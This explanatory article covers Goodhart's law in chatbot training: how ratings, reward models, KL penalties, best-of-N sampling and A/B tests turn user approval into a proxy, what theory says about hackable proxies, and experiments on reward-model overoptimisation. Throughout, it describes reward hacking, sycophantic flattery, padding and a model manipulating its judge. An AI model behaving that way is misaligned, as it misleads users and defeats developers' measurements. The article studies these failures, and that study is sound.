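# Goodhart's law and AI products trained on a proxy for user satisfaction

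## How AI products come to be trained on a proxy for user satisfaction

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone uses it as a goal. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. The law applies to chatbots and other AI products because the companies that build them cannot directly measure their target, which is for an answer to benefit the user, or at least to leave the user satisfied after learning the facts and thinking it over. Companies therefore train their models, and choose between versions of them, using a proxy that they can count or write down, such as a rater's choice between two answers, a click on a thumbs-up button, a return visit the next week, or a rule about what good output looks like.

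Training shifts a model towards whatever scores well on the proxy. The stronger this push, called optimisation pressure, the more the differences between the proxy and the target matter. This could explain some outputs that nobody intended, such as ChatGPT's flattery after an update in April 2025 or the historically false images that Google's Gemini produced in 2024, but that depends on what each company optimised and how strongly.

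### Where the law comes from

The remark grew out of a forecasting failure at the Bank of England, where Goodhart worked on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls helping to estimate how much money people and firms would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which meant that interest rates alone could control the money supply, and the Bank used this as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending. The limits ended in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart attributes much of this growth to the banks, which were now free to compete for deposits. They offered such high interest rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed, which increased the money total without anyone spending more. Similar equations predicted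 poorly in most developed countries in those years, and the worst was almost always the one for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In the standard wording, which Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, repeat, a regularity that someone has observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version comes from a critique of auditing in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," wrote Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, taking the thought from Keith Hoskin, who had attached Goodhart's name to it a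 year earlier. (Strathern's "target" is the number that people have to hit. In the terms used here, that is the proxy.)

Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, whose examples include universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. Those universities rewarded the wrong thing from the start, whereas Goodhart's equation fitted well until it was used to set policy. A chatbot can have both problems. Thumbs-up clicks may favour agreeable answers from the start. A model that predicts people's preferences well on ordinary answers may also fail on the unusual answers that appear only once the chatbot is trained to score well on those predictions.

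Hennessy and Goodhart apply Goodhart's law to machine learning in cases where people know a scoring formula, such as one for credit, and alter their data to suit it, especially the items with the most weight. With a chatbot, nobody has to game the score on purpose, because training is itself a search for outputs that score well.

Proxy failure occurs when optimising a proxy leaves the target worse off than less optimisation would have done. Neither Goodhart's wording nor Strathern's implies this, since a measure can become uninformative without any change in the thing it measures. Proxy failure is close to what researchers call reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal definition on which reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers expected performance on the true objective.

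### From a user's benefit to a reward score

A hypothetical user has a damp patch on a bedroom wall and guests coming on Saturday, and asks a chatbot which sealing paint will cover it. The chatbot could call this a sensible plan, name a type of paint and list five steps for applying it (the paint answer). Or it could reply that paint will hide the stain but trap the water, that a blocked gutter or a leaking pipe is the likely cause, and that the user should find out which before painting (the leak answer). The paint answer is friendly and complete, and it does what the user asked, but if the user follows it, the plaster is coming off the wall by spring.

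The user needs a dry wall. The closest thing a company could ask about is the user's considered satisfaction, which is how they would judge the answer in spring. Even that judgment covers only the consequences that people notice and trace back to the answer. The user may blame the state of the plaster on the age of the house and never connect it with the paint.

Companies usually ask for approval at the end of the conversation, before the advice has had any consequences, so the user has to predict them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the result the user's foresight value: the benefit the user expects, given what they believe once the conversation is over. Those beliefs come partly from the chatbot. A model can therefore raise approval either by giving advice that leads to a better outcome or by making the user more hopeful about a bad one, and a thumbs-up looks the same in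 both cases. For example, someone with a damp wall may click thumbs-up on a plan to fix it because the chatbot called it sensible and they now expect it to work.

Much training data comes from raters, who read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The rater doesn't have the user's problem and may know nothing about the subject. In its simplest form, the choice records only which answer the rater preferred. A slight preference for a tidy list is recorded the same way as a preference based on spotting a dangerous mistake, and a rater who thinks both answers are bad must still pick one. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so a model optimised on them may fail to serve people's long-term interests.

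Human choices are too slow and expensive to collect for every output that a model produces in training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual statistical form, named after Bradley and Terry, ties the numbers to choices in this way:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the paint answer scores one point more than the leak answer, the model predicts that 73% of raters would choose it, and with a gap of two points the figure is 88%. Only the gap has a meaning, and what it stands for is a share of votes, not an amount of benefit. The raters' reasons are gone as well. Wang and colleagues describe this as lossy compression: truthfulness, tone and safety all go into one number, so quite different answers can receive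 the same score, and a fabricated argument can score as well as a valid proof. If numbered steps and a confident tone often went with winning answers in the data, the reward model can credit them in an answer about damp, where they are beside the point.

The paint answer is also an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Because of that last condition, a chatbot that praises a good plan or politely turns down a bad one is not being sycophantic. Padding is another way a chatbot can score well while serving users badly, if raters mistake length for thoroughness.

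### How training uses the score

Building a chatbot begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. The resulting model is knowledgeable but not yet an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a large pre-trained Llama model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good responses written by people or existing models, and the model learns to answer the question.

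The third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the reward model. Given the question about the damp wall, the chatbot writes several answers and the reward model scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Repeated over many prompts, this trains the chatbot to write the kinds of answers that the reward model scores highly.

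Developers usually put a brake on this movement. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) charges the model for moving away from a reference model, typically the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where β sets the price of moving away. Suppose the reference model gives the paint answer half the time and the leak answer half the time, and the paint answer scores one point more. With β at 1, the best the model can do under this formula is to give the paint answer 73% of the time, the same share of raters who would have chosen it. With β at 0.25 the figure is 98%. A preference that about a quarter of raters did not share has turned into what nearly every user gets. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it contains no information about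 whether the move is a good one.

A developer can also optimize for the reward model's score without changing the model that writes the answers. In best-of-N sampling, the model drafts N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Suppose one draft in ten is a paint answer and the reward model scores every paint answer above every leak answer. A user who gets a single draft has a 10% chance of being told to paint. With sixteen drafts the chance is 81%, because the user sees a paint answer if at least one of the drafts is one.

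Products in use combine several proxies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on many reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written specification, and liked by users. Which answer gets the higher total reward depends on the weights as well as the signals. For example, if a correctness signal gives the leak answer 1 and the paint answer 0, and a signal for how much users like each answer gives them 0.4 and 0.9, the leak answer gets the higher total only when correctness has more than a third of the weight. Below that, the paint answer does.

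Some of these signals no longer come from people. For mathematics and code, developers use programs that check the final answer. Elsewhere, an AI judge may replace the human rater, so the score reflects a model's approximation of what people value rather than a person's own rating. But no program can check advice about a damp wall, and Sharma and colleagues still describe human feedback as central to this stage of training.

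### How a company chooses what to launch

OpenAI describes putting a trained model through several tests before releasing it to all users. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the company says it treats them "as a proxy" for how useful the model is. Safety evaluations work the same way and can block a launch. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

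A/B testing is a further round of optimisation against a proxy, rather than a separate check on training. A company that tries several candidates and launches the one with the most thumbs-up clicks is doing best-of-N with whole models instead of drafts, and no KL penalty applies to the choice. One test adds only weak pressure, but the pressure accumulates over many tests. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it, each combining many small changes that it had often tested separately. Even a single either-or choice at each update would select one product out of 32. How much pressure this adds depends on how often the company launches the candidate with the best results, since its staff can overrule them.

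Another proxy for user satisfaction is engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as return visits, message counts or time spent. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the goal is for people to leave "having done what you came for", and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasons that they come back to what is useful. That is often true, but people can also return because an earlier answer didn't solve their problem. Suppose two users ask about a damp wall. One finds the blocked gutter causing it and has no more questions, while the other paints over the damp and returns in spring to ask how to repair the plaster. A count of return visits would rate the answer that led to painting higher.

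### Learned and written proxies

A reward model is a learned proxy. Its developer supplies examples of judgements, and the model learns what they have in common. Companies also use written proxies, such as instructions that a model receives before every conversation and tuning rules like "answer practical questions with numbered steps". That rule works well for a question about putting up a shelf, but for one about a damp wall it can produce clear steps for the wrong repair.

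The two kinds of proxy tend to fail in different places. A learned proxy is least reliable where it had few examples or its raters shared a bias, and a developer has to test its scores to find those places. A developer can inspect a written rule directly, but the rule's usual weakness is cases its author did not consider. The distinction blurs when a company writes down principles and has an AI judge score outputs against them, because how the judge interprets them becomes part of the proxy. A company can delete a bad instruction the day it notices it, but to correct a reward model it must find out which answers the model overrates, collect new judgements on them and train the model again.

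## What theory says about when optimising a proxy fails

A proxy can rank almost every ordinary output correctly and still lead training towards bad ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows this with three abstract outputs, which we can illustrate with the question about the damp wall. Suppose a chatbot gives the leak answer 49% of the time, the paint answer 2% of the time, and otherwise a vague answer that lists some causes of damp and recommends a builder. An answer's quality is the probability that it serves the user. It is 0.9 for the leak answer, 0.6 for the vague answer and 0.4 for the paint answer, which is right only if the stain is old and the wall behind it is dry.

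The proxy score is 60% quality and 40% something irrelevant, such as how reassuring the answer sounds. If reassurance is 0.2 for the leak answer, 0.3 for the vague answer and 1.0 for the paint answer, their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The leak answer rightly scores well above the vague one, but the paint answer scores slightly higher than both.

Under a KL penalty, the optimal model gives each answer its probability in the reference model multiplied by e^(k × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Here k is 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a high k means a weak penalty and strong optimisation pressure.

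| k | Leak answer | Vague answer | Paint answer | Average quality | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 10 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.824 | 0.594 |
| 30 | 91.8% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 0.862 | 0.619 |
| 80 | 83.2% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 0.816 | 0.623 |
| 160 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.650 | 0.630 |
| 320 | 3.9% | 0.0% | 96.1% | 0.420 | 0.639 |

Up to about k = 30, the gain comes mainly from replacing vague answers with leak answers. After that, hardly any vague answers are left, so the score can rise further only by replacing leak answers with paint answers. Each replacement raises the score by 0.02 and lowers quality by 0.5. Once k passes about 121, users are worse off than before any training, and quality falls towards 0.4 as k grows without limit. The average score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the score won't see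 the decline in quality.

Best-of-N sampling produces the same pattern. Quality peaks at 0.84 with four drafts, falls below its starting value at 19, and drops to 0.47 at 100. An ordinary check of the proxy would not reveal the problem, because the correlation between score and quality is 0.88 across the reference model's outputs.

### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its target

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. One is regressional Goodhart, which occurs because a measurement is the true value plus some noise, so the candidate with the highest measurement probably has both a high true value and a lucky error. Suppose a company runs A/B tests on eight versions of a chatbot and launches the one with the most thumbs-up clicks. If chance accounts for half the variance in the results, and both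 quality and noise follow a normal distribution, users can expect about half the improvement that the test showed. They still get an improvement, and stricter selection makes it larger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, since a developer who knows how noisy a measurement is can discount it in advance.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. The paint answer is a similar case, because the score ranks the common 98% of outputs correctly and goes wrong only on a rare one. A reward model could fail in the same way if its raters preferred answers with one friendly sentence to plain ones. Training may then produce answers that open with a whole paragraph of admiration,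 which no rater saw. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the target are correlated, but the correlation stops holding once someone acts on the proxy directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then makes answers longer without making them more informative. Similarly, ending every answer with a question can raise a chatbot's message count without helping users more.

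Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Raters paid a fixed sum per comparison may pick the longer answer without reading either, and sellers may write web pages designed to make a chatbot recommend their products. The model being trained could also be the other party. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated its models as too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically and warned that its results might not carry over to stronger ones. Wang and colleagues now list manipulation of the judge as a separate level of reward hacking. They put sycophancy and padding at a lower level, where training merely amplifies surface features that tend to score well.

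### Proxies that can never do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe no matter what path training takes. They call a proxy hackable if one possible model can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Raising the score on an unhackable proxy can never lower the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy also rewards the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

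This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic on half the days and otherwise does nothing scores higher on the attic-and-bedroom proxy than one that cleans the kitchen every day, but it does half as much good. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of models in which training can shift the probabilities of a model's actions slightly in every direction. On such a set, leaving aside rewards that give every model the same score, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the models exactly as the true reward does.

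The proof relies on averages being linear. A model's average proxy score is the sum of each output's score times its probability, and its average true reward has the same form. Unless the proxy is effectively a rescaled copy of the true reward, some small shift in the probabilities will raise one average and lower the other. This also holds if the developer considers only models that come close to the best possible proxy score, because such shifts are still possible among them.

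A chatbot fits these assumptions fairly well. Its answers have a maximum length, so their number is finite, and training adjusts their probabilities in small steps. Even a proxy that ranks every individual answer correctly can be hackable. Suppose the proxy scores are 0.9 for the leak answer, 0.85 for the vague answer and 0.4 for the paint answer. A model that always gives the vague answer averages 0.85 on the proxy. A model that gives the leak answer 70% of the time and the paint answer 30% of the time averages only 0.75, although its true quality is higher, at 0.75 against 0.6. For the proxy to be unhackable, the gaps between its scores would also have to be proportional to the gaps in true quality. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable.

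They also point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to reward hacking. In the last example, strong optimisation always ends with the leak answer, so any loss along the way would be temporary. The definition counts every pair of models that the proxy ranks wrongly, including pairs that no training run would ever move between. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety, but does not estimate how likely or how bad a failure is.

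Choosing among a finite set of finished models is different, because Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still separates some of the models. They start from the true reward and change it gradually until the order of two models reverses. Before the order reverses, the two models must tie, and a proxy that scores them equally does not rank them in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the proof holds only if the models do not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action.

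The result cannot help with an A/B test of one new version against the old one, because two points always lie on a line. In such a test, a proxy either scores the better version higher, scores the worse one higher or scores them the same. When more versions are compared, harmless proxies usually exist, but a company cannot be sure that thumbs-up clicks are one of them.

### Features that the proxy omits

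In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more specific result about proxies that leave out something people care about. In their model, the state of the world consists of several features, such as happiness and beauty. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The proxy depends on only some of the features. If optimisation settles at the proxy's maximum, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. While any omitted feature is above that value, the optimiser can still raise the proxy by reducing that feature and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

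Whether optimising a proxy makes people worse off depends on where they start. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper (Neth, 2026), illustrates this with two features, x and y, whose sum is the true value, under the limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only x drives y to zero and x to about 4.25. The total then falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2.

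Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition under which optimising the proxy can lower the true value without limit, provided that the features the proxy omits can fall far enough. Neth objects that features may have a minimum that prevents this, and that the condition excludes any scale of value with a lower limit, even though proxies can fail on such scales too. Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then leave the true value lower than it started.

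The damp wall example plausibly meets Neth's condition. Raters reward reassurance and may overlook whether an answer deals with the cause of the damp. Reassuring the user competes with dealing with the cause, because an answer that mentions a possible leaking pipe is less reassuring. If the chatbot currently mentions the cause about half the time, never mentioning it would be worse, however reassuring the answers became.

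Other qualities of an answer fit the theorem less well. Correct spelling, for example, doesn't conflict with any other quality, so training creates no pressure to remove it. Raters also seldom ignore accuracy completely, and the theorem describes only the end point of maximisation, which a developer can avoid with a KL penalty or by stopping early. The qualities at risk are those that raters cannot see and that conflict with something they can see. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying these qualities than for predicting how much of them training will remove.

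### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty is the usual protection against a faulty reward model, but it provably fails when the model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as the sum of true quality and an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Wealth has a heavy tail, since a few people are thousands of times richer than average, while height does not.

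Suppose the scores have a heavy tail because of errors in the reward model, and the chance of an output scoring above t is 1 in t². A model could keep its usual answers 99% of the time and give answers that score 1,000 the other 1% of the time. This would raise its average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 from its original behaviour. If it instead gave answers that score a million once in every 100,000 times, its average score would rise by the same amount, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015.

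A model that goes further into the tail can reach any average score while staying as close to the reference model as the developer likes. Almost all its answers stay the same, so users gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means that training brings no benefit, not necessarily that it causes a disaster.

They also prove that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit if error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. The result differs for heavy-tailed error because an extreme score then usually comes from one enormous error, whereas with light tails high quality usually contributes too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for measurements in general. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law, but if the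 errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, then among the top measurements, higher measurements go with lower true values.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies to language models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the result for the larger model on random text was ambiguous. They then searched directly for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of over 13. Heavy tails therefore do not seem to explain the failures of reward models of this kind, though both models are small by today's standards.

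The assumption of independence is much harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues write that it does not seem to hold in practice, and Gans's example shows why that matters. The score minus the quality is −0.28 for the leak answer, −0.12 for the vague answer and +0.24 for the paint answer, so the error is highest where quality is lowest. All the scores lie between 0.48 and 0.64, so there is no heavy tail, yet strong optimisation still ruins the answers. A real chatbot is likely to have the same problem with flattery, which can win approval when an honest answer would have disappointed the user.

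### Proxies that work only near the starting point

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan give a definition that is narrower than that of Skalse and colleagues and closer to what developers worry about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as covering only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference model. Such a proxy is hackable if the model that maximises it gets less true reward than the reference model. Gans's proxy meets the definition, since its correlation with quality starts at 0.88 and maximising it lowers quality from 0.743 to 0.4.

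A short calculation shows how much protection a correlation gives. Measure quality and score in standard deviations from their averages under the reference model, and call their correlation ρ. Quality then equals ρ × score plus a remainder that has no correlation with the score on the reference model's outputs. Training can change the average of this remainder, but only to the extent that the new model's outputs differ from the old ones, which gives

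gain in quality ≥ ρ × (gain in score) − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average squared proportional change in the probability of the reference model's outputs. In the example, this formula guarantees a quality of at least 0.80 at k = 30 and 0.78 at k = 80, both better than the starting value of 0.743. At k = 160 the guarantee has dropped to 0.64, close to the actual figure of 0.65.

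The guarantee weakens because a rare answer has become common. Between k = 30 and k = 160, χ² rises from about 1 to 12, while the KL divergence rises only from 0.6 to 1.6. A KL penalty therefore increases fairly little in response to the kind of change that weakens the guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a KL penalty on a model's individual actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalising changes in how often the model reaches each situation instead. Kwa and colleagues reply that, with heavy tails, a KL penalty has the same weakness whether it applies to actions or to how often the model reaches each situation.

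Chatbot developers can check the correlation before training by comparing reward scores with careful judgements of the quality of ordinary answers. Many proxies in use probably pass this check, since a company would have little reason to adopt one that didn't. But scores can correlate with quality across all prompts combined and still not do so for some kinds of prompt. For example, better answers might score higher on questions about recipes and software but lower when a user proposes a bad plan.

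The harm a flawed proxy does also depends on how strong the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and always takes the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper proves that the outcome can be acceptable only if the proxy contains a minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences. In the simplest case, possible outcomes fall into many groups, and the agent will be able to reach outcomes in only one group. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to identify a good outcome in every group.

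The amount of information required varies enormously with the assumptions. In that simplest case, if 1% of outcomes are good, there are a million groups, and the agent must reach a good outcome at least half the time, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits of information. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million choices, which is not impossible for a large company to collect. Marklund and colleagues are far more pessimistic because they assume that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

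This theorem applies only loosely to today's chatbots. It assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other outcome or, in an extended version, of every outcome outside its cluster. But a reward model is useful because ratings of some answers are informative about others. The theorem also assumes a near-perfect optimiser, while developers train chatbots with a penalty and usually stop well short of the maximum.

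The same paper has a more encouraging theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. If some of the agent's initial options may be better than others, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure will improve on the starting point, however little information the designer can convey. The reason is easiest to see at very low pressure, where quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and proxy score among the initial options. A proxy with a positive covariance must therefore help at first, even if it does harm at higher pressure. Gans's example follows this pattern, and experiments with reward models have measured similar curves.

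A developer cannot use Goldilocks' Law to find the right level of pressure or to infer that a particular proxy is helpful. Neth considers the strategy of optimising until the target starts to fall, then stopping. The developer would need to know when the target starts to fall, which is hard when the effects take months to appear, as with the damp wall.

### Whether the law explains a failure

These theorems show what optimising a given proxy will do. People discussing real products usually reason backwards from a failure. When a chatbot behaves badly, they point to a number the company was trying to increase and blame Goodhart's law. Companies optimise many numbers and every product has faults, so this diagnosis is nearly always available, and a critic can fairly object that it names the failure without explaining it.

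*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online post, argues that the list of four variants leaves unclear what "Goodhart" refers to. It adds that the regressional variant in particular does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it would be very broad. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves concede that people have stretched the term, perhaps until it became ambiguous.

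Neth prefers the term "proxy failure" and gives conditions under which it occurs, which answers part of the objection. Neth also admits that the model leaves out other causes. Even if developers know that users are becoming worse off, they may not know why, because something unrelated to the proxy could be responsible. Yet Neth then says that language models become sycophantic and deceptive "because that is what users like". This is a plausible hypothesis about one proxy, user approval, but it cannot be established by the theorems. A chatbot could also recommend painting over damp because its pre-training text contained many paint advertisements, or because it does not know what causes damp.

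To separate proxy failure from such explanations, a case must show three things:

1. The developer optimised an identified proxy.
2. More optimisation of that proxy made the target worse.
3. Removing the proxy removes the fault.

Identifying the proxy means naming the signal or rule and showing that the company trained on it or used it to choose a version. "The company wanted engagement" is too vague if nobody knows whether message counts affected training or the choice of version. The faulty outputs should also do better on the proxy than sound answers to the same prompt, as the paint answer does in Gans's example. If they do worse, optimising for that proxy probably did not produce them.

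To show that optimisation did harm, researchers need to compare models trained or selected under different amounts of optimisation pressure, using a measure of the target that is separate from the proxy. If a chatbot gives the same bad answer about paint just as often before reward training as after it, the training did not cause the fault. Regressional Goodhart alone does not count as harm, because further selection still benefits users, though by less than the proxy scores suggest. Optimising a proxy that makes users worse off from the first step does count, even though there is no early period of improvement.

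Removing the proxy while keeping everything else the same tests whether the proxy caused the failure. In Gans's example, a developer could take reassurance out of the score and train again at k = 160. Almost every answer would then be the leak answer, and quality would be 0.9 instead of 0.65. Withdrawing a whole product update gives weaker evidence, because another change in the update could have been responsible. Testing a reward signal requires retraining the model without it, because switching the signal off after training leaves the learned behaviour in place.

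## Experiments that train models on a proxy

Measuring the target separately from the proxy is slow and expensive for a real chatbot, so researchers can instead run a small version of the training process with a target that is easier to measure. They may use a large reward model in place of people, programming problems with automatic tests, or questions with known answers. However, the target in such an experiment is never quite the same as a user's considered satisfaction.

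### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as the model is optimised harder against a proxy. Human raters would have had to make a very large number of judgements, so the researchers instead treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy. The gold model then scored the optimised models' answers.

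The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score, counting the starting model's score as zero:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

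The formulas imply quite different risks for the two methods. With best-of-N, the gold score loses all its gain at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. But the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so if the gold score peaked at 100 drafts, it would take about five million drafts to lose the gain. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its gain after about 2,700. With proxies like these, a company is unlikely to do much damage by picking the best of a few dozen drafts, but it could by training for too long.

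Larger reward models postponed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of reward model, so almost all the benefit of a larger one came from a smaller β. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because it did not raise the gold score at any distance from the starting model. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

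In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with newer models, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach with any N up to 8,192. This peak grew very slowly, in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that fit continued to hold, gaining as much again as between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and on that curve the figure would be 150 million. On either curve, collecting more ratings of the same kind soon becomes impractical as a way to make a proxy safe to optimise harder.

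Neither experiment used human judges, so they can detect only a proxy's errors relative to the gold model. If the gold model overrates flattery, a flattering answer counts as a good one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* names this as its main limitation, since labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. For a chatbot trained on approval, such choices could be the larger part of the problem.

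### Programs that pass or fail

Programs are easier to grade reliably because a computer can run them and check their output. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve short Python problems. They ran the same training four times and changed only the reward. One run used a fixed reward model trained on 1,600 tested programs. In two others, the reward model received new labels every 25 steps for a tenth of the newly written programs. The labels came from an AI judge in one run and from running the programs in the other. The fourth run used the test results directly as the reward.

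| Reward used in training | Final score from the reward | Final score on the tests | Highest score on the tests during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Reward model updated by an AI judge | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Reward model updated by test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The fixed reward model gave the highest scores to the worst programs. By the end of the run that used it, the model being trained was writing fragments of about 17 tokens (pieces of words or code), which almost never worked. This is a clear case of proxy failure because the proxy is known, performance collapsed while the proxy score rose, and replacing the proxy prevented most of the collapse. Some of the decline must have another cause, though, because even the run rewarded on test results finished well below its peak. The fairest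 comparison is between the final scores, which were 0.063 with the fixed reward model and 0.460 with test results.

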